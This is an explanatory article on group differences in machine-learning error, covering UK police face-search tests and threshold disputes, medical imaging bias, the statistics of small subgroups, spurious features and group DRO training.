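British police try to identify unknown people by comparing a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with photographs of people they have detained. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the Police National Database has about 19 million of these custody photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The software, made by Cognitec, scores each photograph for its similarity to the picture and returns a list of the best candidates. A threshold, the score above which the software treats two faces as a match, can limit the list to strong candidates.

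The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), covers 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The researchers searched for 3,914 pictures of them, including selfies and smartphone photographs, among about 180,000 photographs. Nearly all of these were real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

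In 3,513 of the test's searches, the database held another photograph of the person, which the software should have found. In the other 3,914, the database had no other photograph of them, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9 per cent. The three failures were too few for any group to stand out. But without a threshold the software also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates but also some right ones.

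| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, where the laboratory analysed false positives most closely, the false positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black people is a weighted average of 9.9 per cent for the 60 Black women and 0.4 per cent for the 51 Black men. Testing only by ethnicity would have overstated the rate for Black men more than tenfold and understated it for Black women by nearly half.

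A false positive in this kind of search affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, rather than the person in the picture. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect because of a resemblance. The wrong candidates mostly belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a high false positive rate for pictures of Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

### Which error the tester counts

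The laboratory's results at 0.80 look very different depending on which error a tester counts.

| Group | Right person found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The first measure covers people who are in the database and whom the police are looking for, and on it the software works slightly better for Black women than for white men. The second covers people who only resemble somebody else, and on that measure the software works much worse for Black women.

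At 0.90, nobody gets a false positive, but the software finds 97.9 per cent of the Asian people, 91.3 per cent of the white people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people. Black men now have the worst result, at 83.0 per cent. A missed match does not directly harm the man the police fail to identify, but it may matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

A tester therefore has to decide which error matters more before comparing groups, and that depends on the use. A false positive is more serious when the police are looking for a suspect. If they are trying to identify a body, another use the Home Office mentions, a missed match may be worse.

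### One threshold, different degrees of strictness

A shared threshold isn't equally strict for everyone. Pictures of two different Black women tend to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different white women, so more of them pass the threshold. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is 9.9 per cent. For white women, it is 3.2 per cent at 0.75 and 14.9 per cent at 0.70, so the police would have to lower the threshold to between 0.70 and 0.75 for white women to have a rate of 9.9 per cent.

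Each group could instead have its own threshold. If the threshold for Black women rose from 0.80 to 0.85, their false positive rate would fall from 9.9 to 1.2 per cent, and the software would still find 98.0 per cent of the Black women who are in the database. However, someone would first have to classify the face in a blurred picture by race and sex, and the police would be openly applying different rules by race. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids both problems but loses correct matches in groups that already had few false positives.

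The average error rate also depends on the mix of people searched for. At a threshold of 0.70, a search for someone not in the database returned a wrong candidate 34 per cent of the time when all six groups were equally common. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated this rate for other mixes, with the same software and threshold. The rate fell to 15 per cent with the ethnic mix of the national census and to 13 per cent with that of arrests. For searches involving Black women, it was 71.6 per cent in all three mixes.

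The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does, which is true of the totals. Black women were 37 per cent of the wrong top candidates when the searches covered equal numbers of people from each group, and only 9 per cent when they matched the mix of people arrested. But Black women were only 1 per cent of those arrests, so their share of the errors was still about nine times their share of the searches. White men were 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the wrong candidates.

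None of these rates can be applied directly to real police work. The national database is more than 100 times as large as the one in the test, so each picture has many more chances of resembling a stranger. It also probably contains far more white men than Black women, whereas the test used equal numbers. Security cameras produce worse pictures than volunteers with smartphones. The test shows that the software is worse at telling faces apart in some groups than in others, but it doesn't measure how many people the police have wrongly suspected.

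### The dispute over the threshold

Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public, that the laboratory had found bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

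The chiefs' council acknowledged in the documents that the higher threshold had reduced bias across race, age and sex, but recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how much the police lost, because a potential match can be wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90 per cent of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. If the same pattern held in real searches, most of the lost matches would have been false. But a blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score than a clear one, so a strict threshold could also discard many correct matches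 from security cameras. To find out which happened, somebody would have to check how many of the lost matches were correct.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* gives a hit rate of over 99 per cent at the police's setting, and the laboratory found rates that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but the laboratory chose 0.80 for its analysis of false positives, and it aimed to analyse thresholds within the range of operational use.

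The Home Office's main defence was that people make the decisions. A trained operator examines the candidates, an investigator reviews any match, and both must look for other evidence. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match. This safeguard is weakened because the software selects the faces that look most like the one in the picture, which leaves the people checking its results with the hardest comparisons.

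The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but heard about the bias only shortly before the results were published. It complained about this in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement and the position in late 2026

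By the time the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it had bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same volunteers. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows that the two kinds of score no longer overlapped. The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for pictures of different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group.

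This is a better remedy than moving the old software's threshold, because it makes the results fairer without losing correct matches. But differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. At 7,727, the software found 98.3 per cent of Asian men and 90.2 per cent of Black women. The perfect result holds for pictures like those in the test, but poor pictures could lower the scores for genuine matches until the two ranges overlap again. The Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026.

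In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how forces were using face searches. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

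They also found gaps in the human checks the Home Office relies on. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, which makes the results less reliable.

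The inspectors also noted that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had announced the government's plans for such a law and for an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Missed diagnoses behind expert-level accuracy

In medicine, the most dangerous error is often a missed disease. Overall accuracy can hide this error because the affected group may be small and because most people in any group may be healthy. Suppose 1,000 women have a chest X-ray, and 50 of them are ill. If a model misses 25 of the ill women instead of 10, its accuracy for women falls by only 1.5 percentage points, even though half of the ill women go home without treatment. If women are a third of the patients, overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 percentage points.

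In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses by models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports and match specialists in overall performance. Across five collections of chest X-rays from different parts of the world, the models missed disease more often in groups such as women and Black patients, and more often still in Black women. Some diseases may be harder to see in some patients, whoever reads the image. But the models' gaps between groups were larger than those of qualified radiologists, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain all of the difference.

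### Groups that nobody has labelled

The police software could be tested by group because the volunteers had stated their sex and ethnicity. But the group a model fails often has no label in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem hidden stratification. A single label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case, and a model may do well on the common or obvious kinds and badly on the rest.

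One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, and many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" were of patients who were already being treated. The researchers measured the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one.

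The drain is probably acting as a spurious feature, a cue that accompanies the right answer in most training examples but does not make it right. A warning would be most useful for patients without a drain, because their condition may still be unnoticed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all, which is reliable but slow, and depends on the experts thinking of the right ones. They can also examine a model's mistakes for a common feature. Finally, a program can sort the images into clusters by similarity and compare the model's error rates across them. Clustering needs no labels, but it may split the images in ways with no medical meaning. None of these methods is guaranteed to find every failing group.

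### When a gap is only chance

The obvious response to all this is to divide test results into ever smaller groups, but the smaller a group is, the more its score depends on luck. If a model gets a share a of n independent cases right, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy is

a ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n].

Suppose a model is right for 44 of 50 people in a group, or 88 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 88 ± 9, so the model's true accuracy for the group could plausibly be from 79 to 97 per cent. If the model is right for 95 per cent of everybody else, its error rate for the group could be more than four times theirs, or slightly lower than theirs. If the group had 5,000 people and the same measured accuracy, the interval would be 88 ± 0.9, and the model would almost certainly be less accurate for the group than for everybody else.

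Checking more groups makes false alarms more likely. If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent for each of 20 groups, and it is tested on 50 people from each, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one group will score 80 per cent or lower. A developer who always works on the lowest-scoring group could spend months trying to correct a difference that arose by chance.

Several pictures of the same person add less information than the same number of pictures of different people. The National Physical Laboratory ran roughly 590 searches for the 60 Black women in its test and found a false positive rate of 9.9 per cent. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of that rate, a measure of its likely sampling error, would have been about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory gives it as 2.6 points, because a woman whose selfie resembles a stranger's photograph will often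 resemble it in her other pictures too.

Even with that larger error, the interval for Black women runs from about 5 to 15 per cent, far above the rates for white people, so the gap is not due to chance. The size of the ratio is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey put it at almost 100 to 1 between Black and white women, but the white women's rate was 0.1 per cent with a standard error of 0.1. If their true rate were 0.3 per cent, the ratio would be about 33 to 1. Ratios between extreme groups need particular care because they depend heavily on how close the smaller rate is to zero. For example, CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that one leading system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

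The laboratory could detect the gap only because it had deliberately recruited extra Black volunteers. Black people are 4 per cent of the population of England and Wales, so a proportional sample of 401 would have included about 16, perhaps eight of them women. The actual sample included 111 Black people. Splitting the Asian, Black and white volunteers by sex and the laboratory's four age bands would still leave only about 16 people in each group. False positives were more common among people under 42 and among Black women, so young Black women might fare worse than either figure suggests, but the sample is too small to measure this well.

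A test can also miss a real gap, which is easy to overlook under the laboratory's fairness standard because a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 2,010, the replacement software had false positive rates of 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, but the comparison of six groups that included them was not significant (p = 0.068). If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of a gap and does not show that the groups have equal error rates.

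The same applies to the replacement's perfect result between 3,052 and 3,981. If 5 per cent of Black women would trigger a false match, a random sample of 60 would include none of these women about one time in 20. The wide gap between the two ranges of scores makes a rate that high unlikely, but the absence of errors alone does not rule it out.

Under the laboratory's rule, a smaller sample makes a system more likely to pass, because fewer differences reach statistical significance. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the gap to fall below it. A tester who had tested too few people from a group would then have to recruit more before declaring the system fair.

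## Why minimising average loss favours the majority

A large enough test can show that a model works worse for one group, but not why. Minimising average loss can produce such a gap in at least three ways. The groups may conflict, meaning that they need different answers from a single model. A group's examples may be too scarce for the model to learn from. Or the model may rely on a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the right answer for most people but not for the rest. People often confuse these causes because they all produce the same low score. They need separate tests, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

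### Conflict between groups

Suppose a company has to choose one setting for all its customers. On the scale it uses, 90 per cent of them need a setting of −1 and 10 per cent need +1. If the loss is the squared distance between the setting m and what a customer needs, the mean loss is

0.9 × (m + 1)² + 0.1 × (m − 1)².

The average loss is lowest at m = −0.8, the average of everyone's needs. The loss is then 0.2² = 0.04 for a majority customer and 1.8² = 3.24, or 81 times as much, for a minority customer. This ratio depends only on the groups' shares. It would be 9 for a minority of 25 per cent and 2.25 for one of 40 per cent.

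Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the minority has some influence over the setting. If the loss is the plain distance instead, the mean loss for any setting between −1 and +1 is 0.9 × (m + 1) + 0.1 × (1 − m), or 1 + 0.8m. This is lowest at m = −1, where the majority's loss is zero and the minority's is 2. The company would choose the same setting even if the minority made up 49 per cent of its customers.

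Neither calculation involves prejudice or a shortage of data. Both describe a single moment, and the shares would change if badly served customers left.

In lending, for example, the link between applicants' characteristics and their risk of default can differ between groups, so a model that predicts well for one group may predict poorly for another (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*). A lender could fit a separate model for each group, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending decisions based on race or sex, and people commonly interpret it as banning separate models too.

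A developer can test for conflict by fitting a separate model to each group and comparing its errors with those of the shared model. In the example, the separate settings would be −1 and +1, and both losses would fall to zero. The comparison needs plenty of data from each group, because a separate model cannot use other groups' data to learn patterns they share. If the minority's own model does no better than the shared one, conflict is not the main problem. The group's outcomes may be harder to predict from the information available, which is separate from the three causes.

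### A proof in favour of the average

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that any model whose group losses differ from those of the average-loss minimiser has a higher loss than that minimiser on at least one group. This seems to support ordinary training.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another model had different group losses from the model with the lowest average loss, but was no worse for any group. It would then have to be better for at least one group. Because the average weights each group's loss by that group's share of the population, and every share is above zero, the other model would have a lower average loss, which is impossible.

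In the example, moving the setting from −0.8 to 0 reduces the minority's loss from 3.24 to 1 but raises the majority's from 0.04 to 1. No other single setting is better than −0.8 for both groups, and someone could truthfully say so in its defence.

However, the same is true of every setting from −1 to +1. The proof works for any positive weights, not just the groups' shares of the population. If the company gave both groups equal weight, it would choose 0, and any move away from 0 would also make one group worse off. The proof rules out models that another model could improve on for every group, but it cannot establish which of the remaining models is fair. Weighting groups by size counts every customer equally, which is a defensible principle but needs a moral argument.

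The proof also covers only the models under consideration. If the company let each customer choose a setting, both losses could be zero. The proof applies to the model with the lowest average loss in the whole population, but a real network learns from a sample, and its loss may be well above that minimum. A developer therefore cannot use the proof to claim that no change to an existing network would benefit everyone.

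### Scarcity and the fairness-accuracy frontier

A group with few examples can get a worse model even if its members need the same answers as everyone else. If a quantity varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, the average of a sample of n people typically misses the true average by about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 900 people and 0.1 for 100.

Fallah and colleagues examine what such noise does when one model serves two groups. They start from the fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model does at least as well on three measures, namely each group's error and the gap between the two errors, and better on at least one of them. A developer picks a point on the frontier by choosing a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimising

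λ × (error of one group) + (1 − λ) × (error of the other).

In the example, every setting from −1 to +1 is on the frontier. If λ is the majority's weight, the best setting is 1 − 2λ. Weighting by population gives λ = 0.9 and a best setting of −0.8, while equal weights give λ = 0.5 and a best setting of 0.

With limited data, a developer can only estimate the setting that minimises average loss. Suppose the company surveys 200 customers and, by chance, 15 are from the minority instead of the expected 20. The setting with the lowest average loss in the survey is then −0.85. Compared with −0.8, this lowers the majority's loss from 0.04 to 0.02 and raises the minority's from 3.24 to 3.42. The average loss across the whole population rises only from 0.36 to 0.3625, so someone monitoring the average would hardly notice the change.

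Fallah and colleagues prove that the same can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of characteristics. Training on limited data may barely raise the overall loss while increasing one group's error and reducing the other's. The model can then favour one group more than the developer intended.

They divide the extra error caused by limited data into two parts. One comes from noise in the outcomes, such as the bad luck that makes a reliable borrower default. The other arises when the developer must also estimate how people's characteristics vary within each group, and it grows as the true relationship between characteristics and outcomes differs more between the groups.

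This affects whose data a developer should collect. A lender that already knows the characteristics of all its applicants should collect more repayment records from groups that have more weight in its objective, more varied characteristics or noisier outcomes. If it does not know the characteristics and the groups differ greatly, it should collect similar numbers from each, even if it gives one group more weight. The errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample sizes, so halving the errors takes about four times as many people from each group. These results apply to two groups and worst-case data, although Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

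A developer can test for scarcity by enlarging the data set while keeping the groups' proportions the same. If scarcity caused the gap, the gap should narrow. If a conflict caused it, the gap would not narrow, because −0.8 would still be the best compromise.

Changing each subgroup's share of the training data is a less specific test. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) does this with 16,000 chest X-rays. A developer can use the test to find out whether rebalancing would help, but not why. If the company's minority grew to half of its data, the setting would move to 0 and the minority's loss would fall from 3.24 to 1, even though neither group had lacked data.

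### Spurious features in Waterbirds and CelebA

The chest drain that helped a model detect collapsed lungs was probably a spurious feature. Researchers often study such features with two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Only about 56 pictures show a waterbird on land.

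CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. The spurious feature is sex. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 (0.85 per cent) show blond men. A model that misclassified every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Gourabathina and colleagues measured the results of ordinary training on these and other collections.

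| Collection | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comment or not | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| CheXpert | Abnormal chest X-ray or not | 88.6% | 41.7% |
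| GRACE | Whether a heart patient dies in hospital | 95.1% | 93.3% |

In MultiNLI, the cue is a word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the cue is the mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, which is more common in toxic comments. A model that relies on this cue may label harmless comments about these groups as toxic.

The small gap in GRACE is not reassuring, because fewer than 4 per cent of the patients died, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right more than 96 per cent of the time.

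Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, cite earlier results in which ordinary training produced larger gaps. Average and worst-group accuracy were 97.3 and 63.3 per cent on Waterbirds, and 95.7 and 40.3 per cent on CelebA. The two Waterbirds averages probably differ so much because researchers calculate them differently. Unusual backgrounds are much more common in the test pictures than in the training pictures, so some researchers reweight the results to match the training proportions, which raises the average.

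Minimising average loss leads models to use these cues because they predict the correct label for most training examples. In the Waterbirds training data, a model that used only the background would be right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a model that used only the bird was right 90 per cent of the time on any background. The background model would have higher average accuracy, although it would be wrong about every waterbird on land. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a general version of this trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on new data that resembles the training data.

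It is sometimes possible to reduce these failures and still have a high average. On CelebA, Gourabathina and colleagues corrected the last layer of a trained network, which raised worst-group accuracy to 82.8 per cent. Average accuracy after the correction was 95.2 per cent.

A developer can test whether a model relies on a spurious feature by changing only that feature. If the model labels the same bird differently when the developer replaces a water background with land, it relies on the background. This test is harder with images of people, because changing the apparent sex of a face also changes other things in the picture.

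### Why a perfect fit can fail the minority

A network with enough parameters can label every training picture correctly, including every blond man, but may still fail on new pictures of blond men. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave an influential explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*.

In one study, researchers trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, giving each group the same total weight so that the rare groups counted as much as the common ones. In its worst group, the smallest network was wrong about 12.4 per cent of the training pictures and 25.6 per cent of the new ones. The largest networks made no errors in training but were wrong about more than 60 per cent of the new pictures in their worst group, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent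 among models that did not fit their training data perfectly and 42.4 per cent among those that did. Without the equal weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, in which a network fits a training example by its individual quirks instead of a pattern that carries over to new examples. They illustrated this with 3,000 artificial examples. A clear cue matched the right answer in 2,700 of them and conflicted with it in 300, while the feature that determined the answer was very noisy. A network that used the cue would have to memorise the 300 exceptions, whereas one that used the true feature would misclassify about 16 per cent of the examples even with the best possible weights, and would have to memorise about 480. Training tends to find the solution that needs less memorisation, so a large network uses the cue. A small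 network cannot memorise the exceptions, and because they count for more in training, it has to find a pattern that works for them too.

Two checks support this explanation. Large models no longer did worse on the minority when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or when they kept the cue but made the groups equal in size. In both cases, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

### When a linear classifier must ignore the cue

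Garg and colleagues calculated how well the best linear classifier can do in a simplified version of Waterbirds. Each picture has two measurements. The bird measurement averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background measurement averages +2 for water and −2 for land. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier multiplies the bird measurement by a weight b and the background measurement by a weight c, then predicts "waterbird" if the sum is above zero.

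Any weight on the background helps when it matches the bird and does equal damage when it does not. For the group on which the classifier does worse, the distance between the average total and the dividing line, in standard deviations, is

(b − 2|c|) / √(b² + c²).

This distance cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if c is zero and b is positive. The classifier with the lowest worst-group error therefore ignores the background. Its error is the share of a bell curve that lies more than one standard deviation below the average, or 15.9 per cent.

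With the Waterbirds proportions of 95 to 5, the average error points the other way.

| Classifier | Error when background matches | Error when it does not | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for matching backgrounds | 1.3% | 91.0% | 5.8% |
| Ignores the background | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A separate classifier for each group | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Ignoring the cue nearly triples the average error, so a model trained to minimise average loss would not learn to ignore it. Garg and colleagues use the last row to argue for a network with separate parts for easy and hard cases.

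That comparison is too favourable to separate classifiers because it relies on knowing whether the background matches the bird. Anyone who knows this and can see the background also knows which bird it is, but a real system does not have this information. If half of the pictures had matching backgrounds, the background would reveal nothing about the bird, and no classifier using only the two measurements could have an average error below 15.9 per cent. So none can have an error below that on both groups at once. Groups such as men and women are different, because knowing a person's sex does not reveal the correct label.

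### Whether more data or a bigger model helps

A common reply is that the gaps will disappear as data sets and models grow. How likely that is depends on what causes them.

| Cause | More data in the same proportions | More data from the failing group | A larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No help | Moves the compromise towards the group, at the majority's expense | Helps only if the input reveals who needs which answer |
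| Scarcity | Helps, perhaps slowly | Helps most | Cannot supply missing examples, but may use the existing ones better |
| Spurious feature | Little help | Helps by weakening the link between cue and answer | May help or harm |

The best evidence on scarcity comes from Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who trained 255 language models on three collections of text. They increased the computation a hundredfold, dividing it between larger models and more text. They then compared the models' loss on different kinds of text by fitting

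(loss on one kind) / (loss on a reference kind) = γ × F^δ,

where F is the amount of computation and γ the starting gap. A negative δ means that the gap narrows in relative terms, and a positive δ means that it widens.

Gaps between academic subjects narrowed. In models trained on one of the collections, the humanities began 29 per cent behind science and mathematics and ended within 5 per cent. The models also improved on every national variety of English, but not all the gaps between varieties narrowed. Canadian English caught up slightly with American English, while the gap for Singaporean English stayed about the same. Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English, by 0.3 to 0.9 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation. On one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other but finished about 5 and 2 per cent behind American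 English, respectively.

Across ten varieties, the trend correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers collected the test texts. This suggests that scarcity of text contributes to the trend, though the ten countries differ in many other ways. Adding more text in the same proportions evidently improved performance more slowly on the less common varieties. A relative gap can also widen while the absolute gap shrinks. If two losses fall from 1.00 and 1.05 to 0.60 and 0.64, the relative gap grows from 5 to nearly 7 per cent, but the absolute gap falls from 0.05 to 0.04. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the trends may not continue at the size of commercial systems.

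Larger models can be more accurate for the worst-served group and still widen the gap between groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared four families of models that process pictures and text, with about 4 to 90 billion parameters. Average and worst-group accuracy both tended to rise with size. In the LLaVA family, however, the accuracy gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points as average accuracy rose from 68 to 71 per cent. A patient seeking a diagnosis would reasonably care most about accuracy for their own group, but the wider gap could matter more when people are competing for jobs.

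Making a model larger is least reliable as a remedy when the problem is spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested many models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object could each agree or conflict with the correct label. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the label and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The amount of training data remained correlated with accuracy in every case. This result favours adding data over adding parameters, but it comes from a comparison of existing models, and larger datasets may help because they are more varied.

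Other training choices can reverse the effect of size, which helps explain why researchers have disagreed about it. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, started from pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Larger ones generally did better on the worst group, by up to 40 percentage points, but only when the researchers had suitably balanced the answers in the training data, such as "blond" and "not blond". Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as the networks grew. Sagawa's finding that large networks harm the minority therefore depends on how the networks are trained.

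Even among recent models, one with a better average can still do worse on some questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about pictures. There were 4,342 questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one from the same family did not. Some such reversals would occur by chance, but 13 types of question showed the pattern in more than one family. The result concerns types of question, not groups of people, so it is only indirect evidence about bias.

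When groups' needs conflict, more data can clarify the conflict but cannot make the outcome fairer. A larger model helps if it can tell which customers need −1 and which need +1, and if the company may treat them differently. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) points out that a system built for more people will probably include more subpopulations, which may disagree about what counts as good performance. If one community wants a content filter to remove a word that another uses proudly about itself, more posts will not settle whether a shared filter should remove it.

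## Training for the worst-off group

Average-loss minimisation gives each group influence in proportion to its size. A developer can change that by minimising something else. The worst-group objective is the largest of the group losses, and the developer looks for the model that makes it as small as possible:

minimise, over all available models, the maximum of L_g over all groups g,

where L_g is the mean loss on group g.

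The company in the earlier example must choose one setting for a majority that needs −1 and a minority of 10 per cent that needs +1. Minimising the average squared distance led to a setting of −0.8, with losses of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Minimising the largest group loss instead leads to a setting of 0, where both groups have a loss of 1, but the average loss rises from 0.36 to 1. The setting would still be 0 if the minority were 1 per cent of customers, because this objective does not take the groups' shares into account.

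Apart from fairness, this objective is useful when a developer does not know who will use the model. The average loss over any mix of these groups cannot exceed the largest group loss, so keeping the largest loss low also keeps the average low.

### Group DRO, step by step

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made it practical to train neural networks for the worst-off group, using an algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not need group labels to make predictions.

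The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. The weights start out equal and always add up to one. With the weight update in the form that Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, write out, a round goes like this:

1. Measure each group's current loss L_g on a sample of its examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × L_g), where η is a small number that sets the pace, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
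3. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose the company starts at a setting of −0.8, with weights of 0.5 each and η = 0.1. The majority's weight grows to 0.502 and the minority's to 0.691, which become 0.42 and 0.58 after rescaling. The weighted loss now has a slope of −1.92, so raising the setting reduces it. A step of a tenth of the slope's size moves the setting to −0.61.

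| Round | Setting at the start | Majority loss | Minority loss | New weights (majority, minority) | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.42, 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 2 | −0.61 | 0.15 | 2.59 | 0.36, 0.64 | −0.43 |
| 3 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 2.05 | 0.32, 0.68 | −0.27 |

After a few more rounds, the setting overshoots 0 and the majority's loss becomes the larger one, so the majority's weight rises again. The swings shrink until the setting settles at 0 with equal weights.

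An earlier algorithm switched at every step to whichever group was doing worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some cases. Their algorithm shifts weight between groups gradually, which avoids the instability and adds less than 5 per cent to the running time. Their proof that it finds the best model covers only convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

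### Why a perfect fit defeats it

A network that has memorised its training examples has a training loss close to zero for every group, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point on CelebA, the photographs in which few blond people are men, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1 per cent with both group DRO and ordinary training.

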